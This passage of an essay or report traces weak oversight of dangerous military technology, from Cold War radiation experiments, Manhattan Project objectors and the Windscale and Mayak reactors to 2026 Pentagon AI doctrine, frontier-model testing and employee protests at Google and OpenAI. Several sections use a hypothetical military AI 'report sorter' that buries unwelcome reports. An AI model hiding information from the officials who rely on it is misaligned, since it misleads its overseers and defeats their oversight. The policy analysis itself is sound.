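In 1994 President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate government radiation experiments on people from 1944 to 1974. Its October 1995 report identified nearly 4,000 experiments, many of which used small doses of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm. The committee found only patchy evidence that Wilson's rules had reached experimenters. Some studies of soldiers at atomic bomb tests seem to have gone ahead as training, without the consent procedure the rules required.

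The committee also found that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, not only to protect military secrets. In a 1947 memorandum, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that no document be released if it referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The commission was a civilian agency, so putting a programme under civilian control did not by itself prevent concealment.

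A recent AI example is milder. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without telling the public. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but unreleased, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the report, the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

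A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That may accurately describe current practice, since the disputed passages are about the future. Without the full text, outsiders cannot judge how far the doctrine prepares for a change.

Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, so more of the rules may become secret. An annex can properly conceal how an intelligence agency uses a model, but if it also contains the limits on that use, a developer without access to it could not tell whether its customer was breaking those limits.

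### Reviewers inside the organisation

Wilson made each service secretary responsible for approving his own service's experiments and ensuring that they followed the rules. The senior reviewers of autonomous weapons are also all Pentagon officials. Two of the three at each stage are civilians, but they work for the defence secretary, so they cannot provide civilian ethical review in the sense used here. An insider can still be a good reviewer if they have enough staff and some distance from the people who want the programme to continue.

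Congress created one such insider in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The office is part of the Pentagon but independent of the services, and its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves test plans for major autonomous weapons, judges whether testing has been rigorous enough, and sets standards for monitoring weapons after they enter service.

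In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said the cuts would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The services and other Pentagon offices still test weapons, and the statute that created the office remains in force, so Hegseth reduced independent testing without abolishing it. About half as many staff must now check a growing number of AI systems, many of which change with every software update.

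The Pentagon's smaller Responsible AI Division is also short of people. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026), which covered an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan were unfinished.

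The division belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which now answers to Emil Michael's research and engineering office. Michael therefore oversees both the people who promote military AI and the people who write its ethical guidance. He is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development.

The GAO also asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's six responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be reassuring because it shows the teams had checked. The sample is small, and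 some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

Testing of frontier models has also moved closer to the military. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under it, companies can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the NSA administers the classified benchmarks. The Treasury leads the wider effort with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and they consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

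NIST is a civilian agency within the Commerce Department. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, thought the new process might build on that work because of the centre's extensive technical expertise. In July the Commerce Department still described the centre as responsible for assessing models.

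The NSA, the Pentagon agency that was already using Mythos, breaks into foreign networks, so it has a reason to want a model that hacks well. A test showing that the model does so can therefore reveal both a danger to the public and a useful tool for the agency. The NSA can also test the model harder than a civilian office could, because it knows how real attacks work and can keep its benchmarks secret from rivals. Its testing is only modestly less open than NIST's, because NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require NIST to publish its results.

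A larger gap is in what the government tests for. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal policy has shifted from safety, such as making AI act according to human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A hacking benchmark would not reveal that the report sorter buries unwelcome reports. Companies may also decline to take part, so the order does not create compulsory civilian review of frontier models. The main examiner under the order is also a possible customer for those models.

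### After a court stopped the anthrax vaccinations

The Pentagon began compulsory anthrax vaccination in 1998. Hundreds of service members refused, and some left the service or faced courts-martial. The government had licensed the vaccine in 1970, but critics argued that the licence covered anthrax caught through the skin, as wool workers catch it, not anthrax inhaled from a weapon.

In December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan, of the federal district court in Washington, sided with a group of anonymous plaintiffs and ruled that the military could not use troops as "guinea pigs for experimental drugs" without their consent or a presidential waiver. Eight days later the FDA declared the anthrax vaccine safe and effective against the inhaled form of the disease, and Sullivan lifted most of his order. In October 2004 he found that the FDA had failed to give the public a proper chance to comment, and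 he stopped compulsory vaccination again.

President Bush did not use the waiver power that Congress had created in 1998. The Pentagon instead sought an emergency authorisation under a law passed in July 2004, and the FDA granted it in January 2005. Vaccination could resume, but service members had to be free to refuse without punishment. In December 2005, after taking public comments, the FDA again found the vaccine effective. The Pentagon announced in October 2006 that vaccination would again be compulsory for many troops, and the courts later upheld the FDA's finding.

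A civilian court stopped a military programme in this case, which no outside body has done to a military AI system in the disputes described so far. The Pentagon eventually got most of what it wanted, after two years and with a better record of evidence. The soldiers receiving the vaccine raised the objection, not its maker, so the case is closer to a dispute over how to use a product than to a developer trying to withdraw one.

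### Urgency, secrecy and elected command

Urgency is the best reason for an exemption when the enemy is already attacking. In a memorandum on drone defences signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. A reviewer who refuses a request must sign an explanation.

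Deadlines like these keep the review in place, and soldiers under drone attack can reasonably ask for them. But a hurried reviewer may find it easier to approve a doubtful system than to explain a refusal. Still, a 10-day review is better than none, and it suggests the Pentagon does not need an open-ended waiver for every urgent case.

The older cases also suggest that outside review can be fast. The FDA took less than two months to act on the Pentagon's request in 1990, and about as long for the emergency authorisation in 2005. Two months is far too long for a decision during a battle, but officials choose most AI systems well before one begins. The radiation experiments went on for 30 years, so urgency cannot explain the lack of review in most of them.

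Secrecy is a weaker reason for exempting military programmes. Publishing how a sorter works may teach an enemy how to get past it, but a government can give reviewers security clearances. The GAO's staff regularly examine classified programmes. In 1995 Clinton's committee recommended that an independent panel review any classified experiment on people, and that nobody be able to waive the subjects' consent. The committee had investigated experiments conducted without these safeguards, and the public learned about many of them only after some of the subjects had died.

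The administration mainly argues that elected leaders should answer for the use of force. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not an ethics board or a software company. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 promises clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations' assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz notes that this gives responsibility to the military chain of command instead of outside regulators.

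The Wilson memorandum is a problem for this argument. Wilson was a civilian appointed by an elected president, and he gave the right order, but his subordinates often failed to carry it out. The public could not hold anyone responsible for rules it had never seen. The 1998 law on soldiers' consent makes better use of elected command because it requires the president to decide openly. Voters would find it much harder to hold a deputy secretary to account for quietly waiving the review of an autonomous weapon.

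NSPM-11 also limits what a developer can do if official review fails. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether a company may keep an off switch that works only with the government's approval. Agencies must also ensure that their AI is reliable and controllable, so a system that buried urgent reports would fail that standard. But the agency using the system would decide whether it had failed, and the developer could not switch it off while waiting for the decision.

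## Researchers who objected and what happened to them

The people who know most about a system's dangers usually work on it. When official review is weak, they can argue with their managers, sign a petition, refuse a task, resign or tell the public. Their employers can listen or take away the access that gave these researchers their knowledge of the system.

Researchers' objections are unusually well documented for the Manhattan Project, the US atomic bomb project of the Second World War, because most of its files are now open. General Leslie Groves ran the project for the US Army, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs.

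### After the German bomb proved not to exist

Many of the scientists joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943. He had no access to intelligence on the German programme, and the warning supported his request for faster work. At about that time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort.

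By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while any doubt remained. In late November 1944 an Allied team inspecting captured laboratories reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, but the American project continued at full speed.

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, lists several reasons his colleagues gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

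Robert Wilson, who led a research division, tried to have the question discussed openly. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalled putting up notices in early 1945 for a meeting on the "impact of the gadget". Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. About 20 people attended.

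Oppenheimer pointed out that the founding conference of the United Nations would soon open in San Francisco. He argued that if the delegates designed the peace without knowing about the bomb, the military might keep it secret afterwards. The meeting agreed that the laboratory should finish the bomb and demonstrate it. Oppenheimer's argument was serious, but it applied only until the conference ended. The conference closed on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test, and there is no sign that anyone at Los Alamos then proposed to stop.

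### Why Rotblat left

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. His doubts began in March, when, by his account, Groves said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said he made up his mind in October, after James Chadwick, head of the British team, told him the Germans were not working on a bomb.

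When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the project's secrets. He had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. Rotblat showed that agents had invented the conversations in the file. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. The project lost one physicist, but because his colleagues didn't know his other reasons, his resignation gave them no cause to question their own work. He first published those reasons 40 years later.

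Conscience may not fully explain why Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that his superiors pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists in the project. Chadwick could calm matters by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, writes that Chadwick also wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool to rebuild the physics department. Brown calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own account, "but no less noble". Rotblat could have wanted to leave, and Chadwick also had reasons to let him go. The claim that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds also depends largely on later accounts, because he had to give a different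 reason at the time.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory tried from inside the project to influence how the atomic bomb was used. On 11 June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, signed a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning and suggested demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

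The Franck committee argued mainly from the risk of an arms race. It wrote that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and that the race would begin the morning after the first demonstration. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) A surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, if such control was possible. If it wasn't, the United States should hide the bomb for as long as it could and use the time to build a larger stock. The committee was therefore asking for a limit on use, as Anthropic did in 2026, rather than an end to the project.

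Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck left the report with an assistant, and Compton attached a note saying that the committee had overlooked the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

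A four-man scientific panel gave the government its opinion of the proposal on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, which Oppenheimer signed for the panel, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that scientists disagreed, but that they themselves could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Five days later the Interim Committee, the group under Stimson that handled bomb policy, again concluded that the United States should use the bomb without warning (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). So officials considered and rejected a demonstration, but neither they nor the panel seriously considered the Franck committee's ideas about international control.

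Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project and had signed the Franck Report, next tried to reach President Truman with a petition. His first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. He reminded colleagues in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes. According to a note to *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, the first version got 59 signatures, so he softened it to win more.

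The final text of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. In it, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the peace terms and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to make the decision himself, in light of the moral responsibilities involved.

At Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, 67 people signed the petition before the military stopped it from circulating. Officers said it revealed that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures, arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure. Most of the workforce could not have signed, because Groves told people only what they needed to know for their jobs, and many did not know they were making a bomb.

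Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. It passed from Compton to an Army officer and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Groves later looked for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets to the British but found none.

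The fates of the other signers are less clear. Two official lists in the archives sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but he cites no document that states the lists' purpose. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted the work.

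### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, a group of scientists objected from a much stronger position. The Soviet test of August 1949 led some officials and physicists to call for a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which would use a fission bomb to set off a far larger fusion explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Army, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

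The General Advisory Committee met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October 1949, after hearing from the State Department, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (reproduced in Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). They hoped American restraint would set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. They thought instruments could probably detect a foreign test, and existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with.

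The Atomic Energy Commission's members split three to two against the hydrogen bomb and told Truman that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman then consulted his secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman. The chairman repeated his objections at their last meeting before the announcement, and Truman reportedly asked in reply whether the Russians could build the bomb. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work on it would continue.

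In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded that the advisers had been basically right. He argued that very large fission bombs would have protected the United States even if the Soviets had gone ahead, and would have given it time to catch up. But Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb in 1949, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. York's case holds up fairly well against this because, unlike the advisers' hope of limiting the weapon by example, it does not depend on Stalin following the American lead.

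### Oppenheimer's hearing

Truman overruled the advisers without punishing them, and Oppenheimer remained chairman of the committee until 1952. In December 1953, under President Eisenhower, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its letter of charges mostly concerned his past Communist associations, but it also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and discouraging others from working on it.

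A three-man board held a closed hearing in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviets. The Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned him closely about the 1949 advice. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the statement he signed had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort.

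The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission also decided against restoring it, by a vote of 4–1. The Commission's majority based its decision on defects in his character and on his associations, and said it gave no importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb.

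Los Alamos National Laboratory lists Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb among the Atomic Energy Commission's grounds for removing him, although the Commission's majority denied relying on it. Wilson, who worked under Oppenheimer during the war, thought the hearing had more to do with a quarrel over Air Force strategy, but admitted that he was passing on academic gossip.

The surviving records support a suspicion of bad faith. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman and a leading advocate of the Super. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the day after the decision, so the Commission could have ended his access by letting it lapse. It looks as though Strauss wanted to discredit Oppenheimer publicly. That does not establish why the other commissioners voted with Strauss, and Oppenheimer's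 lie gave them a separate reason to do so.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) refers to a "flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". This finding concerns how the Commission treated him and does not settle the argument over motive.

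### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use AI to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, and Google took a small contract to help. The contract became public in March 2018. Within weeks more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They feared that the software would help choose targets for drone strikes. Google replied that it only flagged images for human review. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen people reportedly resigned.

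On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

The protest changed what Google did, but Maven continued with other suppliers. Palantir became the main supplier and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for a system built on the project. The Pentagon later raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

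Google also became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. The company said they had disrupted work, but the organisers said some of those dismissed had only been watching.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. The company needed nobody's permission to do so. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google won its Pentagon contract five months later.

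### Letters and a resignation in 2026

In February 2026, when Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was about to expire, employees at two of Anthropic's main competitors, Google and OpenAI, tried to keep the Pentagon from turning to another company when one refused its terms. They published a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". More than 300 people from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI had signed it by 27 February, and hundreds more signed in the following days. They asked their companies to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. They argued that the government's strategy depended on each company fearing that another would give in. More than 100 Google employees made a similar request in a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist.

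OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon that same evening. The letter may have contributed to the amendment on surveillance a few days later, but the wider public criticism may have too.

The clearest resignation over the deal came on 7 March, when Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, announced that she was leaving. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected largely to the haste, which Altman had partly conceded by calling the deal rushed. On 9 March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief, acting in a personal capacity.

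In late April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They reasoned that nobody at Google could see what the model was doing on a classified network, so promises about its use would be worthless. Google's classified agreement became public within days.

Like the Maven protesters, the people who signed these letters objected to what the armed forces might do with a working product. They did not report that a model was misaligned. Researchers who give that warning would be more like the engineers who pressed for safer nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

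### What gives an objector leverage

Scarce skills give researchers the most leverage while a system is still in development. In 2018, Google was competing for a small number of machine-learning specialists and could not risk losing many of them over a minor contract. But once the report sorter is on the ministry's own computers, it will keep working even if all its makers resign. Researchers also have little leverage if they leave one at a time, as when Rotblat left Los Alamos, which could easily spare him.

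A security clearance lets an engineer see what is going wrong, but the government can revoke it. Oppenheimer lost his influence over weapons policy along with his clearance. In November 1946 Groves advised the new Atomic Energy Commission to consider removing staff about whom there was "derogatory information", and Wellerstein thinks Groves probably meant Szilard, among others. Google's staff could organise against Maven partly because they could discuss it at work without a clearance. A model on a classified network may have only a few cleared engineers, who would be easy to identify if the press learned of a fault.

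Rotblat could not explain himself, even to people who already knew about the bomb, because he was bound to secrecy. Someone who reveals classified information today risks prison, and private confidentiality agreements can also deter people from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

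American law bars defence contractors from retaliating against employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. This protection does not cover telling a newspaper, and work for intelligence agencies falls under separate rules. A California law in force since January 2026 protects staff who assess safety risks at large AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it might not protect an engineer worried about a military use.

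This leverage shrinks when another supplier will take the work. The joint letter was a sensible attempt to prevent that, but it needed the companies' leaders to refuse together, and the signers could not make them. Substitution would matter less to an engineer who thinks a particular model is faulty, because the engineer gets what they wanted if the ministry replaces the faulty sorter with a sound one from a competitor.

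### Engineers and elected governments

Many people think engineers should not have such leverage over military policy, because nobody elected them, they may know little about the enemy, and a few thousand employees of one company do not represent the country. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued along these lines in a 2019 Washington Post article opposing policy-making by technology executives. Compton and his colleagues took a similar view in 1945, telling the government that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems, though they still recommended using the bomb.

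The principle does not oblige anyone to work on weapons. An engineer who resigns leaves the decision with the government and only declines to help carry it out. A whole company's refusal affects policy more, especially if the company is the only supplier, so the objection to its refusal is stronger.

The principle doesn't justify what Groves did either. In his petition, Szilard asked the president to decide, but Groves, an unelected general, kept it from him. Truman did hear the case against the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and rejected it. If a government then punishes the advisers who made such a case, as the Commission appeared to do in 1954, later advisers have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

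## Reactors and weapons kept in service despite known dangers

The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb and the Google staff who opposed Maven objected to technology that would work as its makers intended. Other defence equipment is dangerous because it has a fault or because nobody fully understands it. Nuclear reactors and warheads are the closest precedents for a suspect AI system that a state keeps running. Several stayed in use after insiders recognised a danger, because the armed forces badly wanted what they provided.

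In all these cases the government owned the equipment, so it rarely had to compel a private company. The arguments took place among its own officials, laboratories and contractors.

### Windscale and the hydrogen bomb

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. The United States had ended wartime nuclear cooperation in 1946, so British engineers worked largely alone. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The story of the Windscale Piles*, they chose air cooling because a water-cooled reactor that lost its water might force the evacuation of a large area, and Britain had too little empty land. Each reactor, or "pile", was a large block of graphite with channels full of uranium in aluminium cans. Fans drove air past the cans and up a tall chimney. Air cooling removed the danger of losing cooling water, but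 it sent a constant stream of air over metal that could burn.

The demand for bomb material reduced the safety margin before the piles started. In 1950 scientists realised that the aluminium cans would absorb too many neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going. Lowry (2017), drawing on the historian Lorna Arnold, describes workers trimming the cans' cooling fins at the site to meet a tight timetable. Smaller fins absorb fewer neutrons but also carry away less heat.

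By the mid-1950s the government also wanted tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, for a hydrogen bomb that it hoped to test before an international ban. Staff loaded the piles with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. The lithium absorbed neutrons, so they added slightly enriched uranium to compensate.

The graphite posed another danger because neutrons knock its carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy. If this energy escapes all at once, it can heat the pile enough to set the fuel alight, so operators released it deliberately from time to time. They shut off the main fans and ran the pile at low power until the graphite was warm enough for some atoms to move back into place. This gave off heat, which spread the release through the rest of the graphite.

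On 7 October 1957, operators began the ninth such release on Pile No. 1. The next morning, the instruments seemed to show that the graphite was cooling too soon, so the operators heated it again. But the thermometers were placed where the pile was hottest in normal running, not where it was hottest during a release. An official inquiry concluded that the second heating came too early and too fast and burst at least one can of uranium, which caught fire. Later investigators have suspected a lithium-magnesium cartridge instead.

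On 10 October workers looked into the channels and saw fuel glowing red. They pushed out the fuel around the fire and tried carbon dioxide, which did not help. Tom Tuohy, a senior manager, decided to use water, although it could react with the hot metal to produce hydrogen and cause an explosion. Lowry quotes him telling the inquiry that they were "quite honestly frightened of the water". Tuohy's crew turned on the hoses and shut off the air, and the fire went out on 11 October.

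*England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* (Flynn, 2023) reports that the authorities destroyed milk from 200 square miles of countryside after the release. Estimates put the eventual toll at about 100 cancer deaths, though health studies suggest it was lower. The harm would have been worse without the chimney filters that John Cockcroft, a leading nuclear physicist, had insisted on. Colleagues had mocked the filters as an expensive delay, but the filters caught roughly 90% of the escaping radioactive material, according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*.

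Some Windscale workers later said they had warned that the safety margins were getting too thin. Nobody with authority appears to have asked for a shutdown before the fire. Operators understood that the graphite stored energy, but after eight earlier releases, the ninth probably seemed routine.

### Why Macmillan withheld the report

Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry, ran the laboratory that designed Britain's nuclear weapons, so he was one of the main users of the pile's output. His committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits between 17 and 25 October, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons on 29 October that the Atomic Energy Authority, which operated the site, had received the report the day before (Hansard, 1957).

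According to Hansard, Macmillan called the Wigner release "a routine maintenance operation" on 8 November, and an MP asked him to consider a completely independent committee for any future accident. The government published a summary that partly blamed the staff's errors of judgment, but Macmillan kept the full report secret. He was trying to persuade the US Congress to share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain again, and he feared that an account of weak organisation at Windscale would help the plan's American opponents.

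That reason no longer applied once the two countries signed their new agreement on 3 July 1958, but the government did not release the full report until January 1988. Until then, the staff who had put out the fire could not cite the report's criticisms of the instruments and the management.

The fire permanently shut down Pile No. 1. A technical committee recommended running Pile No. 2 again once it had better instruments and other modifications (Hansard (1958)), but the Authority never restarted it. Newer reactors at Calder Hall, next to Windscale, could by then make plutonium, so Britain could do without Pile No. 2.

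### Saving the uranium at Mayak

The Soviet Union started its first plutonium reactor in June 1948, at the secret site in the Urals now called Mayak. The aluminium tubes that held the uranium soon corroded and leaked, and in January 1949 the plant had to shut the reactor down for major repairs.

The engineers could empty the reactor by dropping some 39,000 pieces of uranium out through the bottom, as the designers had intended. This would keep workers at a distance but damage the pieces, and the country did not have enough uranium for a second load. Some accounts say the reactor might have stood idle for a year. Alternatively, workers could pull the uranium up through the top into the reactor hall, sort it by eye and reload whatever was sound. Uranium fresh from a reactor is intensely radioactive, and everyone involved understood that this would expose the people in the hall to dangerous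 radiation.

The project's leaders chose to save the uranium. They answered to Lavrenty Beria, the member of Stalin's inner circle who oversaw the bomb project. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, went into the hall and inspected pieces of the uranium himself. Yefim Slavsky, the plant's chief engineer, later said that Kurchatov would have died if he had stayed to sort them all.

The reactor was running again by late March, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Figures published decades later put the average dose for the reactor's workers that year at about 940 millisieverts, or 47 times the 20-millisievert annual limit now common for radiation workers. Leaks and other repairs contributed to that dose, so it doesn't measure the harm of this decision alone. Studies of Mayak workers have found more cancers than normal, but attribute many of them to plutonium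 inhaled at the neighbouring chemical plant.

The argument from rivalry was about as strong in this case as it ever is. The United States had the bomb, and Soviet leaders believed that a year without a reactor could mean a year without a deterrent. They were probably right about the delay. It is much less certain that the delay would have endangered the country, since the Americans had not attacked in the four years when only they had the bomb.

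Mayak is the clearest of these precedents for leaders knowingly accepting harm to keep production going. It differs from an order to run a system against its makers' advice, because Kurchatov shared the goal and nobody is known to have argued for the longer shutdown. Workers at a closed site under Beria could hardly refuse. Much of the story comes from memoirs, so the exact choice the leaders discussed is less certain than the radiation doses.

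### American reactors outside the licensing system

The US Energy Department needed plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, and it also judged whether its own reactors were safe enough to make them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed commercial power stations, had no authority over these reactors. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that one reviewer had called the department's former safety office "a toothless watchdog". The next year, GAO's *Environmental, Safety, and Health Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense* found that the department had run reactors beyond their expected lifetimes and relied too heavily on visual inspection to find cracks in them.

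After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington asked the national academies of sciences and engineering to review the department's larger reactors. The National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987) covers four of them, one at Hanford in Washington state and three at Savannah River in South Carolina. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), the reviewers concluded that neither the department nor its contractors fully understood how the reactors might behave in a severe accident, and that such an accident could not be ruled out. Officials admitted many of the faults.

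Hanford's N reactor had a graphite core like Chernobyl's and lacked the containment building that surrounds most commercial reactors. It shut down automatically on 28 December 1986 because a water-flow monitor gave a false reading, according to *Safety Concerns Shut Reactors at Government A-Weapons Plant* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1987). The Energy Department kept it off for safety improvements that it expected to take about six months. But in February 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium", and the department put the reactor on standby and never restarted it.

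Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so warheads need fresh supplies. The Savannah River reactors were the only US source, and the Department of Energy kept them running after the National Academies warned about their safety.
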